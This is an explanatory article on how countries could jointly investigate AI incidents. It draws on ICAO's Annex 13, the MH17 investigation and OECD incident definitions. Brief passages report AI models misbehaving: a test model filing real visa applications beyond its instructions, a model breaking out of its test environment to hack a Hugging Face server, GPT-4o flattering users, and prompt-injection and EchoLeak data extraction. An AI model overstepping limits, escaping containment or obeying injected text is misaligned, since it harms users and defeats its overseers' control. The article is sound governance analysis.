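# International Investigation of AI Incidents

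## Why AI incidents cross borders and what an investigation is for

An international investigation of an AI incident is an inquiry in which two or more countries work together to find out how an artificial intelligence system caused harm. Such investigations are needed because a company can train a model in one country, license it to a customer in a second, run it on computers in a third and serve users almost anywhere. A fault can therefore harm people on one continent when its cause is on another. In June 2026, for example, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) run by the American company OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In civil aviation, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international flight, has provided an agreed procedure for accidents involving several countries since 1951. AI has no such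 procedure, though several parts of one exist.

### Incidents and near misses

Several incident databases and proposed reporting schemes borrow their definition of an AI incident from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines one as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. This broad definition covers deliberate misuse as well as malfunction, and counts financial loss as damage to property.

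A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as "AI hazards" rather than incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions and finds that others classify them differently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts near harm as an incident. The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, applies its reporting duty to "serious incidents", in which harm has already happened.

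The definition of an incident can determine whether anyone investigates a case. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an episode that the developer Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Its staff had told a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Officials processed none of them, and the department reported no breach of its systems. The episode would probably not count as a serious incident under the European definition. But it looks like a "control incident" under voluntary guidance that three US agencies published that October, because an agent took significant actions that nobody had instructed and crossed limits its operator had set. Such an event counts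 whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer.

### One failure, four countries

A hypothetical case shows how one AI incident can involve several countries. A company in the United States trains a language model. A firm in Singapore uses the model to build an agent that renews prescriptions, and both the model and the agent run on rented servers in Finland. Clinics in Kenya subscribe to the service. The agent starts renewing weekly prescriptions for methotrexate, an arthritis drug, as daily ones, and within two weeks several patients are in hospital with poisoning.

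The doctors can see what happened but cannot tell why. The American company may have updated the model and made it worse at reading dosage abbreviations. The Singaporean firm may have edited the agent's standing instructions, or connected it to a faulty drug database. A stranger may have hidden text in a patient's record that redirected the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Each of these causes would produce the same symptoms in patients but require a different fix.

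| Country | Party | What it holds | What the government there can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Developer | The model itself, its version history, training records and safety tests | Question the developer and demand its records, where domestic law provides the power |
| Singapore | Deployer | The agent's instructions, its connecting code, its tool settings and the clinics' requests | Do the same with the deployer |
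| Finland | Computing host | The machines, and stored data that the host itself may be unable to read | Order the host to preserve or hand over data |
| Kenya | Clinics and patients | Prescriptions, medical records, and the extent and timing of the harm | Interview witnesses and stop the clinics from using the agent |

Contracts make the scattered information even harder to bring together. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* describes a December 2025 discussion among 36 experts from 12 countries. Participants said that developers understand how the model behaves and deployers see what it does in the world, but confidentiality clauses typically keep each from the other's data. Each can then plausibly blame someone else. In the methotrexate case, the Singaporean firm could blame the update and the American company could blame the instructions, and both might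 be sincere.

### What a safety investigation is for

At least four kinds of inquiry could follow from the poisonings, and people easily confuse them because they all want the same records.

A safety investigation looks for the causes of an incident to prevent a repeat, not to assign blame or liability. Under the EU's regulation on air accident investigation, No 996/2010, investigators gather and analyse information, determine causes or contributing factors and, where useful, recommend changes. Sidhu and colleagues also treat prevention as the main goal of analysing AI incidents. In the Kenyan case, safety investigators would ask why the agent turned "weekly" into "daily", why no check caught the error, and whether other clinics using the same model face the same danger.

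A regulator investigates whether a company met its legal duties, and the inquiry can end in a fine or an order to withdraw the product. Police and prosecutors investigate whether somebody committed a crime. If an honest design mistake caused the incident, they may close the case before anyone learns much about the design.

The fourth kind is the company's own review. It is usually the fastest and best informed, since the company already has the logs and the engineers. It is also the one in which the company under investigation picks the questions and decides what to publish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that developers have poor incentives to share some findings, and that outsiders cannot check an analysis that stays in an internal database.

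The usual argument for keeping safety investigations separate from regulation is that separation encourages candour. An engineer who explains which safeguard failed, and when the company knew, helps to prevent the next accident, but as Hoefer notes, the same explanation is just as useful to a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor. American aviation deals with this partly by splitting the work among agencies. Pilots send confidential reports of close calls to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but leaves rules and penalties to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the difference between regulatory and non-regulatory agencies as a design question for AI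 reporting.

Victims want somebody to answer for the harm, and an inquiry that doesn't assign blame can look like a favour to the company. In aviation, courts and regulators work in parallel with the inquiry and can still hold somebody responsible. This safeguard is weaker for AI at present, because in many countries courts and regulators have little power over the companies concerned.

### Where the evidence is and where the authority is

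A government's power to compel people and companies is territorial. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some other rule permits it. A parliament can still pass laws about what foreigners do. The EU AI Act covers companies worldwide that place AI systems on the European market, and it requires many of them to appoint a representative in the EU. But Kenyan inspectors cannot enter a San Francisco office and copy a server, and a Kenyan court order has no force there until an American authority gives it effect. A country can press a foreign company to cooperate by threatening to shut it out of the country's market, but the threat is weaker if that market is small.

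This matters most for evidence about the model, which is usually held in the developer's country. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups: system factors, such as training data and design choices; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered; and cognitive errors, which are observable flaws in how the agent handled that information. Evidence about training comes almost entirely from the developer. To re-run an incident, investigators also need the exact model version and settings, which only the developer can supply if the model is proprietary.

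The cause of an incident can be hard to find even with all the evidence. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company tentatively explained that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have caused the problem in combination. An outside investigator with only the conversation transcripts would have had little chance of working that out. The same limit applied to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that allowed a malicious email to extract confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could list candidate causes from the public advisories, but to settle on one they would have needed activity logs, records of the model's reasoning and documents about Microsoft's defences.

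Investigators can sometimes find the evidence they need without the developer. If the Singaporean firm had mistyped an instruction, the error would be in its own files, and investigators would hardly need to examine the model. If the model were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download it, investigators in Nairobi could test it themselves, though they would still lack the training records. But in general, the earlier a cause arose in the system's history, the more an investigation depends on the developer and on the government that can compel it to answer.

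That government may have little reason to act, since nobody on its territory was hurt. It may also lack a body fit for the job. The Future Society's participants described a split inside countries as well as between them. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have much of the technical expertise but no enforcement powers, and they depend on companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models. Regulators have enforcement powers but often lack the expertise. In the United States, where several leading developers are based, experts were still asking for a federal agency to investigate AI incidents in September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026).

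### What exists today

Duties to report incidents are the most developed part of the existing rules. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report a serious incident within 15 days, within 10 if someone has died, and within 2 if it has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In October 2026 a White House task force told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately, and then began to design a process for disclosure.

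Other jurisdictions have fewer reporting duties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only three provisions that state both a deadline and a penalty for missing it, two of them from the EU. Existing duties are also tied to the territory of the jurisdiction that wrote them. Article 73 requires a report to the authorities of the EU member state where the incident occurred, so poisonings in Kenya would not trigger it. They would probably fall outside SB 53 too, because its definition is based on catastrophic risk, stolen model weights, loss of control and models that deceive their developers. The Kenyan health ministry might therefore learn of the American update from a newspaper.

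Cooperation among governments on AI safety is voluntary. The main forum is the network of national safety institutes launched in November 2024, which works on testing methods and cannot order anyone to hand over documents.

Police cooperation has legal force. Mutual legal assistance treaties let prosecutors ask a foreign government to collect evidence for them, and the Budapest Convention of 2001 commits its parties to help one another obtain electronic evidence of crimes. These channels are for criminal cases, so a safety investigator who suspects a bad software update rather than a crime generally cannot use them.

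None of the AI laws described here gives a foreign government the right to take part in an investigation. In aviation, Annex 13 lets a country with a defined stake in an accident appoint an accredited representative to join an investigation that another country leads. The closest equivalent for AI is Article 74 of the EU AI Act, which lets national authorities and the European Commission propose joint investigations of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more member states. But it only lets them propose investigations, and it doesn't apply to governments outside the EU. Annex 13 would cover an airliner crash caused by an AI failure, but not the methotrexate case, where Kenya could do little except ask to take part.

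### Proposals, and an endorsement from industry

Proposals to fill the gap come in four main kinds. The first would copy aviation's division of roles and give the affected country, the developer's country and the deployer's country each a defined part in a single investigation. A second, more modest kind would have countries keep shared incident records, so that investigators in one country can see that the same model has failed in another. The Future Society recommends such shared repositories, along with secure channels for incidents that affect several jurisdictions. A third would give coordination to the AI safety institutes, whose staff already know one another and the technology. The most ambitious would create a new international agency, or a treaty with binding duties to notify and cooperate.

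OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the aviation model. At a conference in San Francisco on 15 September 2026, he said that some accidents are unavoidable with a new technology and pointed to the FAA and the NTSB as examples to follow (The News International, *Altman says AI accidents are coming*, 2026). He said the worst accident OpenAI had seen was a recent one in which one of its models broke out of its test environment and hacked into a server of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*, 2026). In the same conversation, he said he was "very confident" that the industry could develop AI safely (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI's Sam Altman 'Confident' Industry Can Police AI Safety*, 2026).

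His endorsement carries some weight because he heads a company that such a body would investigate, but it does not settle how to investigate across borders. The FAA and the NTSB are national agencies, and neither could compel a manufacturer in Toulouse to open its files. When an Airbus crashes in the United States, American investigators work with French ones because Annex 13 gives France, as the country of design, the right to take part in the investigation.

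## How countries share an air accident investigation

Annex 13 puts one country in charge of an air accident investigation and gives several others the right to take part. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, adopts and amends the rules. The current text is the thirteenth edition of *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), which replaced all earlier editions on 28 November 2024. Its numbered provisions are either Standards, which use the word "shall", or Recommended Practices, which use "should". Countries must follow a Standard or notify ICAO that they do not, but they need only try to follow a Recommended Practice. For example, the duty to investigate a crash is a Standard, while publishing the early facts of a prominent case within 30 days is a Recommended Practice.

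Provision 3.1 makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation. Provision 3.2 requires every country to have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. The regulator may have approved the aircraft or licensed the airline, so its decisions can be among the causes of an accident.

Countries applied most of these rules in very bad conditions after the loss of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. On 17 July 2014 the aircraft, a Boeing 777 flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, crashed in eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The wreckage fell on farmland held by armed groups fighting Ukrainian forces. Six days after the crash, Ukraine handed the investigation to the Netherlands. The edition of Annex 13 that applied at the time differed from today's in some details.

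### The countries with a role

A country's rights under Annex 13 depend mainly on its connection with the aircraft. Annex 13 defines each role narrowly enough that it is usually clear which country holds it.

| Role | Which country holds it | In the MH17 case |
|---|---|---|
| State of occurrence | The country in whose territory the accident happens | Ukraine |
| State of registry | The country whose register lists the aircraft | Malaysia |
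| State of the operator | The country where the operator has its principal place of business | Malaysia |
| State of design | The country with jurisdiction over the organisation responsible for the type design, meaning the design common to all aircraft of that model | United States; United Kingdom for the engines |
| State of manufacture | The country with jurisdiction over the organisation responsible for final assembly | United States; United Kingdom for the engines |

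When ICAO first wrote the rules, an airline's aircraft were normally registered in its own country. Because of leasing, many are now registered in another country. The rules for the State of the operator (the airline's country) apply separately only to these aircraft, and only if that country has taken over some or all of the registry country's functions.

Any other country that supplies information, facilities or experts at the lead country's request may appoint a representative to the investigation under provision 5.23. Russia joined the MH17 investigation in this way by providing radar and communication data. Australia joined after Ukraine asked for its help, according to *Accredited Representative* by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

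From 26 November 2026, the thirteenth edition extends the same rules to remotely piloted aircraft that hold an airworthiness certificate or fly under an operator authorisation. When one of these aircraft crashes, investigators have a right to examine the pilot's ground station and the data link as well as the wreckage. From the same date, the definition of the State of manufacture includes the country where a company assembles that station.

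### Notification and the duty to investigate

The State of occurrence must act first. Provision 4.1 requires it to notify the States of registry, operator, design and manufacture with minimal delay and by the quickest suitable means. It must also notify ICAO if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kilograms or is a jet. It may not delay the notice because details are missing; it sends those later.

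If the State of occurrence does not know that anything has happened, the duty to notify falls instead on the State of registry or of the operator, which must inform the State of occurrence and the States of design and manufacture. This is most likely with a "serious incident", aviation's term for a near miss with a high probability of an accident. According to a note in Annex 13, an accident and a serious incident differ only in the result.

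Provision 4.6 requires countries that receive a notice to send whatever relevant information they have about the aircraft and crew as soon as possible, and to say whether they will appoint a representative. The operator's country must also report any dangerous goods on board.

Provision 5.1 requires the State of occurrence to open an investigation into an accident. It must also investigate a serious incident if the aircraft is above 2,250 kilograms, while for lighter aircraft an investigation is only recommended. The State of occurrence also has to protect the wreckage. If one of the other four States asks for the evidence to be left undisturbed until its own representative has seen it, the State of occurrence must comply as far as is practicable. The State of registry leads the investigation when an aircraft comes down on the high seas or anywhere else outside national territory.

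If the State of occurrence does nothing, other countries have a weak fallback. Under provision 5.1.3, the State of registry, or after it the States of the operator, design and manufacture in that order, may ask in writing to take over the investigation. If the State of occurrence agrees or does not reply within 30 days, the country that asked should investigate with whatever information it can get. An express refusal blocks the request. Even when a country does take over, the provision gives it no automatic right to enter the crash site or see evidence held in the State of occurrence.

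Notification was quick in the MH17 case. The aircraft's last recorded data came at 13:20 UTC, and Ukraine's air accident bureau opened an investigation the same day. The Dutch Safety Board's *Preliminary report Crash involving Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777-200 flight MH17* (2014) records that the bureau sent its notification at about 06:00 UTC the next morning to Malaysia, the United States and ICAO, and also to the Netherlands and Australia, which had lost citizens. Three Dutch investigators arrived in Kyiv that evening, according to the board's brochure *MH17 Crash*.

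### How Ukraine delegated the MH17 investigation

A State of occurrence may delegate all or part of an investigation to another country, or to a regional investigation organisation, if both sides agree. Annex 13 distinguishes between instituting an investigation and conducting it. The State of occurrence institutes an investigation when its authority learns of the accident and sends out the notifications. Conducting the investigation means doing the work and issuing the reports. A country that takes over the whole investigation becomes responsible for the final report, but the State of occurrence usually keeps that responsibility if it delegates only part. Either way, the State of occurrence must still use every means to help.

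Ukraine delegated the whole MH17 investigation to the Netherlands on 23 July 2014. Two documents record the transfer: a memorandum of understanding between the two governments, and an agreement between the Ukrainian bureau and the Dutch Safety Board, the Netherlands' independent investigation body. Ukraine requested the transfer because the flight had left from the Netherlands and many Dutch citizens had died, according to the board's *Questions and answers concerning the investigation into flight MH17*.

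The Netherlands led the investigation because Ukraine asked it to and it agreed. Being the country of departure and having lost citizens would not have entitled it to lead. Under Annex 13, the country of departure has no role of its own, and a country whose citizens died has fewer rights than any other participant. The Netherlands was also not among the countries that could have asked to take over if Ukraine had failed to act.

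Another advantage of the transfer was that Ukraine did not lead an inquiry into its own decisions, although the board did not give this as a reason. One question for investigators was how Ukraine had managed the safety of flights over a conflict zone. In March 2026 ICAO adopted an amendment, applicable from November 2028, that lists delegation as a possible response to conflicts of interest.

Ukraine then became a participant, with its own representative on the Dutch-led team. The flight recorders reached the investigators on 22 July, and the British air accident agency extracted their data at Farnborough between 23 and 27 July, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Appendices to report Crash of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17* (2015). It is normal to borrow a laboratory in this way. Annex 13 recommends it for any lead country without adequate equipment, and its guidance acknowledges that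 many countries have none.

Getting access to the crash site was much harder. Provision 5.6 gives the investigator-in-charge, the person who runs the inquiry, "unhampered access to the wreckage", but Ukraine could not provide this in territory it did not control. Ukrainian investigators made a few short visits between 19 and 21 July, and a Malaysian team went on its own initiative from 22 to 24 July. Both passed their photographs to the Dutch. The Dutch team waited in Ukraine into August, went home, and did not begin recovering wreckage until 16 November. Trains and trucks then carried it out of the area, and the last trucks reached an air base in the Netherlands in mid-December. The board later rebuilt the front of the aircraft there from the pieces.

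### What an accredited representative may do

Under Provision 5.18, the States of registry, operator, design and manufacture may each appoint an accredited representative, normally someone from the national investigation authority. Any of these States must appoint one if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kilograms and the country leading the investigation asks it to take part.

Provision 5.25 entitles the representative to take part in every aspect of the investigation. A representative may:

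- visit the scene and examine the wreckage;
- obtain information from witnesses and suggest lines of questioning;
- have full access to all relevant evidence as soon as possible, with copies of the documents;
- join in recorder read-outs, component examinations, tests and simulations;
- attend the meetings where the team discusses its analysis, the causes and the recommendations;
- make submissions on any element of the investigation.

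The representative does all this under the control of the investigator-in-charge. For instance, an American representative who wants to ask a Ukrainian air traffic controller a question can propose it but cannot insist on a separate interview. The lead country may also restrict countries that joined under provision 5.23 to the matter they helped with.

Each representative may bring advisers, some of whom come from the companies whose products and conduct are under investigation. The airline proposes advisers to assist the representative of the State of registry or of the operator. Boeing, as designer and manufacturer, can propose its own engineers to the American representative. A company's staff often know things that nobody else does, such as how to convert a recorder's raw values into speeds and temperatures, but they also have an interest in the result. Annex 13 therefore places them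 under the supervision of a government official. The advisers must give the lead country all the relevant information they have, and they may not reveal the investigation's progress or findings without its consent.

The practical work on MH17 followed this pattern. Dutch investigators spent a week at Malaysia Airlines in January 2015, and in February they met the American investigation agency, the NTSB, in Washington and Boeing in Seattle. Later that month the participants gathered for the first of three progress meetings. Malaysia sent eight people, Russia seven, the United States four, the United Kingdom three, Ukraine two and Australia one. Russia, which later disputed the findings, was represented at all three meetings.

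Countries that do not take part in these meetings still have duties. If the lead country asks, provision 5.14 requires any other country to provide all the relevant information available to it. Under another provision, a country must hand over pertinent information without waiting for a request if the aircraft used, or would normally have used, its facilities or services before the accident.

### Countries whose citizens died

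Under provision 5.27, a country whose citizens died or suffered serious injuries may appoint an expert. The expert may visit the scene, see the factual information the lead country has approved for release, follow the progress of the investigation and receive the final report. The expert has no right to take part in recorder read-outs or meetings about the causes, or to comment on the draft report.

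Countries whose only connection to a crash is that their citizens died have limited rights in the investigation. This can seem harsh, because their governments face the bereaved families, but the passengers' nationality alone doesn't help investigators explain why the aircraft crashed. The passengers on one flight may also come from many countries. On MH17 they came from ten, and giving all ten countries full rights would have added several delegations with no technical connection to the aircraft, the airline or the airspace.

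A country whose citizens died in an accident can obtain more than the limited rights this gives it. Australia, which lost 27 people on MH17, would have had only those rights, but it gained an accredited representative on 20 July because Ukraine had requested its assistance. The ATSB then helped with the preliminary report, attended two progress meetings and received the draft final report for comment. Indonesia and Germany, which had also lost citizens, supplied experts but did not become formal participants with accredited representatives.

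### Recordings, statements and the courts

To keep witnesses candid, provision 5.12 restricts the use of certain records for anything other than accident investigation. The list includes:

- cockpit voice and image recordings;
- statements that investigators took from witnesses;
- communications between people who were involved in operating the aircraft;
- recordings from air traffic control;
- medical and private information;
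- investigators' opinions and analysis;
- the draft final report.

A court, or another authority the country has designated, can release a protected record after applying what ICAO calls a balancing test. If someone wants to use the record in legal proceedings, the authority must first be satisfied that an important disputed fact cannot be settled there without it. The authority then weighs the benefit of disclosure against the damage to the current investigation and future ones. The factors include whether the record points to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent, and whether the authority can remove identifying details. Separately, countries must keep cockpit audio from the public.

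The published final report has no such protection. Annex 13 only recommends that countries consider limiting the report's use in court, for example by admitting the facts but excluding the analysis.

Provision 5.4.1 requires a safety investigation to be separate from any proceedings that apportion blame or liability. But both need the same wreckage and recorders, so the lead country has to coordinate with the judicial authorities. One suggested solution is for a court official to carry the recorder to the laboratory and keep legal custody while the investigators read it.

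After MH17 was shot down, a Joint Investigation Team from the Netherlands, Australia, Malaysia, Ukraine and Belgium ran a criminal investigation to identify and prosecute the perpetrators, according to the Dutch national prosecutor's office in *Joint Investigation Team's reaction to OVV report* (Landelijk Parket, 2015). The Dutch Safety Board investigated the cause and concluded that a Buk surface-to-air missile had brought the aircraft down. It calculated a launch area of 320 square kilometres, but finding the exact launch site was outside its mandate, according to the Board's *Buk surface-to-air missile system caused MH17 crash*.

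The safety and criminal investigations were separate, but their investigators were in regular contact. Safety investigators attended a forensic meeting of the criminal team in September 2014, and in March 2015 the Dutch Safety Board gave the prosecutor the flight data. Raw flight data is not on the current list of protected records, unlike cockpit voice recordings. The board also withheld pictures of some suspected missile parts from publication to avoid hindering the criminal case, although it had shown the parts to the countries taking part in its own investigation.

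Some of the evidence stayed outside the shared process. The board checked its findings on the cause against classified material from Dutch and foreign intelligence services, and reported that the material confirmed them. It could not publish the material for national security reasons, so readers cannot verify this themselves.

### Reports, deadlines and replies

Annex 13 sets a time limit for most of what the lead country has to publish or circulate.

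| Step | Time limit | Provision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary report to the countries involved and ICAO, for aircraft above 2,250 kg | 30 days after the accident | 7.1 and 7.4 | Standard |
| Public preliminary report, for events that draw heightened attention | 30 days after the event | 5.4.6 | Recommended Practice |
| Comments on the draft final report | 30 days, or 60 if a country needs longer | 6.3 | Standard |
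| Public final report | As soon as possible and, if possible, within 12 months | 6.5 | Standard |
| Public interim statement, if the final report is late | Each anniversary of the event | 6.6 | Standard |
| Reply to a safety recommendation | 90 days after the date of the letter | 6.10 | Standard |

A preliminary report describes the established facts and the investigation's progress, but does not determine the cause. The Dutch Safety Board sent its draft to the accredited representatives on 29 August 2014, and all of them responded. The Board published the report on 9 September, 54 days after the crash and roughly three weeks past the limit, and said the case's complexity had caused the delay.

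Before publishing the final report, the lead country must send a draft for comment to the States of registry, operator, design and manufacture and to every country that took part. It should also send the draft to airlines and manufacturers through their governments. If a country objects to a passage, the lead country must include the substance of the comment in the report or, if the objecting country prefers, append the comment. Appended comments may cover only specific technical points on which the countries could not agree. A participant can therefore put its disagreement on the record, but it cannot veto a finding or delay the report indefinitely. Every country that has the draft must keep it confidential until the report is published.

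The board circulated its draft on 2 June 2015. Countries had 60 days to respond, the normal period before the 2024 edition shortened it. The participants held a closing meeting on 11 and 12 August, and the final report appeared on 13 October, almost 15 months after the crash.

Other investigations take far longer, and some never produce a public report. If no report or interim statement appears within a reasonable time, a participating country may ask the lead country for permission to publish the safety issues itself. If the lead country does not reply within 30 days, the participant should publish them after consulting the other participating countries. A clear refusal prevents this, as it does with the fallback for starting an investigation.

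Provision 6.8 of Annex 13 requires the investigation authority to recommend urgent preventive action at any stage of the investigation, to foreign authorities as well as its own. A country that receives a recommendation has 90 days to describe what it has done or is considering, or to explain why it will do nothing. It must also monitor any action it takes. Annex 13 does not require the country to accept the recommendation, so a government that refuses and gives its reasons has complied fully. If new and significant evidence emerges after an investigation closes, the country that conducted it must reopen it. If a different country instituted the investigation, that country must first consent.

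### What the system depends on

The procedure works largely because of arrangements made before any crash, the most basic of which is ICAO membership. ICAO has 193 member states, so when an airliner crashes, the country where it happens has almost certainly already accepted a duty to investigate, and the countries that hold the evidence have accepted a duty to share it. If these countries had to negotiate from nothing after every crash, the wreckage could deteriorate before they agreed.

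Registration and certification let investigators quickly find the right countries to involve. Every airliner carries marks that identify its State of registry and a serial number that investigators can use to trace its history. One organisation, under the jurisdiction of one government, is responsible for its type design. Investigators can therefore compare the wreckage with an approved design and know which engineers to call. AI models have no settled equivalent of registration or certification.

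Flight recorders supply evidence that does not depend on anyone's memory or goodwill. Annex 6 to the convention specifies what aircraft must record. The recorders are built to survive a crash, and several countries have laboratories that can read damaged ones. The MH17 investigators had the data within ten days of the crash, nearly four months before they began recovering the wreckage.

Finally, a country needs someone qualified to send as its accredited representative. Thormodsson (2026), in *Update from ICAO Accident Investigation Section*, counts 14 manuals on accident investigation alongside Annex 13. The ones ICAO publishes include guidelines for training investigators and a template that a country can fill in to create its own procedures. Another manual explains how neighbouring countries can set up a joint regional organisation and share the cost. Countries still differ in capacity,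 so the system allows them to borrow laboratories and experts or delegate the work altogether.

### Differences, and the limits of ICAO's role

Countries can depart from a Standard in Annex 13 even though it uses the word "shall". Article 38 of the Chicago Convention allows this if the country notifies ICAO of the difference between the rule and its own practice. After adopting an amendment, ICAO invites its members to notify differences or confirm that they comply (European Commission, 2026). Under a decision by the Council of the European Union (2026), the European Commission submits a document on any difference to the Council for approval, and the EU member states then jointly express the resulting position.

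Article 26 of the convention itself imposes three duties that a country cannot opt out of. When an aircraft from one member country has an accident involving death or serious injury in another, the State of occurrence must open an inquiry, let the State of registry send observers, and give that State the report and findings. A country can opt out of much of Annex 13, including the time limits and the rights of the State of design, as long as it declares that its practice differs. Annex 13 contains no penalty for a country that misses a deadline or withholds evidence.

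National or regional agencies investigate air accidents and decide what the final reports will say. ICAO does not normally investigate. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that the organization helps only when the responsible country asks, usually by sending an observer or clarifying the rules. In the MH17 case, it advised the Dutch Safety Board on procedure and had an observer at two of the three progress meetings. Apart from such help, ICAO receives notifications and reports and maintains a public library of final reports.

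## Identifying AI incidents that concern several countries

A fault in an AI model can be harder to recognise than an air crash, which leaves wreckage in one place and plainly needs investigating. The fault may appear as a few wrong prescriptions in Kenya and a few more in Peru, and the doctors in each country have no way of knowing that the same model produced both. Before the two governments can investigate together, somebody has to notice the connection and judge whether the case needs international involvement, since most AI failures do not.

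Shared incident records help people notice connections between cases, but judging which cases need other countries' involvement requires a threshold. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no working criteria for escalation, their term for passing an AI incident from national handling to an international response, and proposed their own.

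### How the OECD grades incidents

Perset and Aranda sort events into five grades by the harm involved. According to a summary by techUK, a British technology trade association, a hazard could plausibly lead to an incident, and a serious hazard to a serious incident or a disaster. A serious incident involves serious harm, such as a death, and a disaster disrupts a whole community or society.

The grades measure only how bad the harm is or could be, not how many countries an event affects, although the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a blog post introducing the definitions, lists geographic scale as one aspect of harm. A medication error that kills one patient is a serious incident even if the cause is entirely local. A flaw that exposes clinics in thirty countries to the same error remains a hazard until it hurts somebody, though other governments may care far more about it.

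According to Gomez and colleagues, the OECD classified near misses as hazards because its experts could not reliably distinguish them from other events that caused no harm. A search for hazards can therefore return both narrowly averted disasters and warnings about things that have never happened.

### From news stories to records

The OECD applies its definitions in the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a public database that it builds from news coverage. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process as it stood in 2025. A commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event". The OECD then uses language models to sort the events tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.

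A small model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events that look unrelated to any incident or hazard, and the larger GPT-4o classifies the rest. The models work first from a summary of each event and then from the individual articles. If the two results disagree, the event gets the label that most of its articles received. Another model, o3-mini, then uses three articles from different outlets to write a title and summary and fill in details such as the country, the type of harm and the people affected.

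The last step is to group related events. Software finds the ten existing summaries closest to each new one by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two texts match once a model has converted them into lists of numbers. The model o3-mini then determines whether any of the ten belongs with the new event.

Grouping news stories by incident matters most for cross-border cases, but it relies on the wording of the coverage. Two stories about the same scandal will usually produce similar summaries. But if a single model update caused prescription errors in Kenya and Peru, the summaries could differ because one story was about a careless clinic and the other about a software supplier. Delay can also split one incident into several. The OECD's monitor collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later coverage will probably appear as a separate event. Findings from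 an investigation normally come out long after those four days.

The OECD does not verify the news stories in its AI incident monitor. In September 2026 the monitor still relied on the press, and the OECD acknowledged on its *AI Incidents* page that the monitor was "not the final product" and that the media probably cover only a small subset of incidents.

The OECD's main addition in 2026 was an analysis of the data, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*. It sorts the reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and synthetic media, and tracks how each theme's share of the coverage changes. A falling share does not mean that the problem is easing. Gomez and colleagues note that reports of discrimination by AI fell in 2025 without any evidence that discrimination itself had fallen.

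The OECD also runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, in which companies that develop advanced AI describe how they manage risk. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* begins a series on submissions under version 2.0 of the framework. Readers can use the framework to compare companies' precautions, but it is not a register of individual incidents.

### What a standard report contains

News stories rarely name the version of a model, so the OECD has also designed a form that governments, companies and victims could fill in themselves. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible items from four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's own portal for product recalls. They kept 29 as criteria, only seven of which are mandatory. Ten of the 29 appear in at least three of the four schemes, and the other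 19 fill gaps, such as technical details of the model.

| Subject | Mandatory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| The incident | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; who is submitting the report; supporting material | Date of first known occurrence; countries; name and version of the system; organisations that developed or deployed it |
| Harm | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; whether someone used the system wrongly or in an unintended way |
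| People and planet | None | Groups affected; effects on human rights; OECD AI principles involved |
| Economic context | None | Industry; business function; link to critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data | None | Link to the training data |
| Model | None | Link to the model; usage rights; link to the interaction of several AI systems |
| Task | None | What the system does; how autonomously it acts |
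| Other | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

The form does not require people to say where an incident happened or which model was involved. A valid report of the methotrexate poisonings could leave out Kenya, the date, the agent's name and both companies. This makes sense for a form that anyone can use, because a patient may not know which model a clinic relies on, and an incomplete report is better than none.

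Perset and colleagues let other reporting schemes make more of the criteria mandatory. For cross-border investigations, the best candidates would be the country, the developer and the system's version, because an official in one country needs them to find failures of the same model in another. The OECD planned to test the form by opening the monitor to public submissions, and was still developing that option in 2025.

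### What investigators can learn from the records

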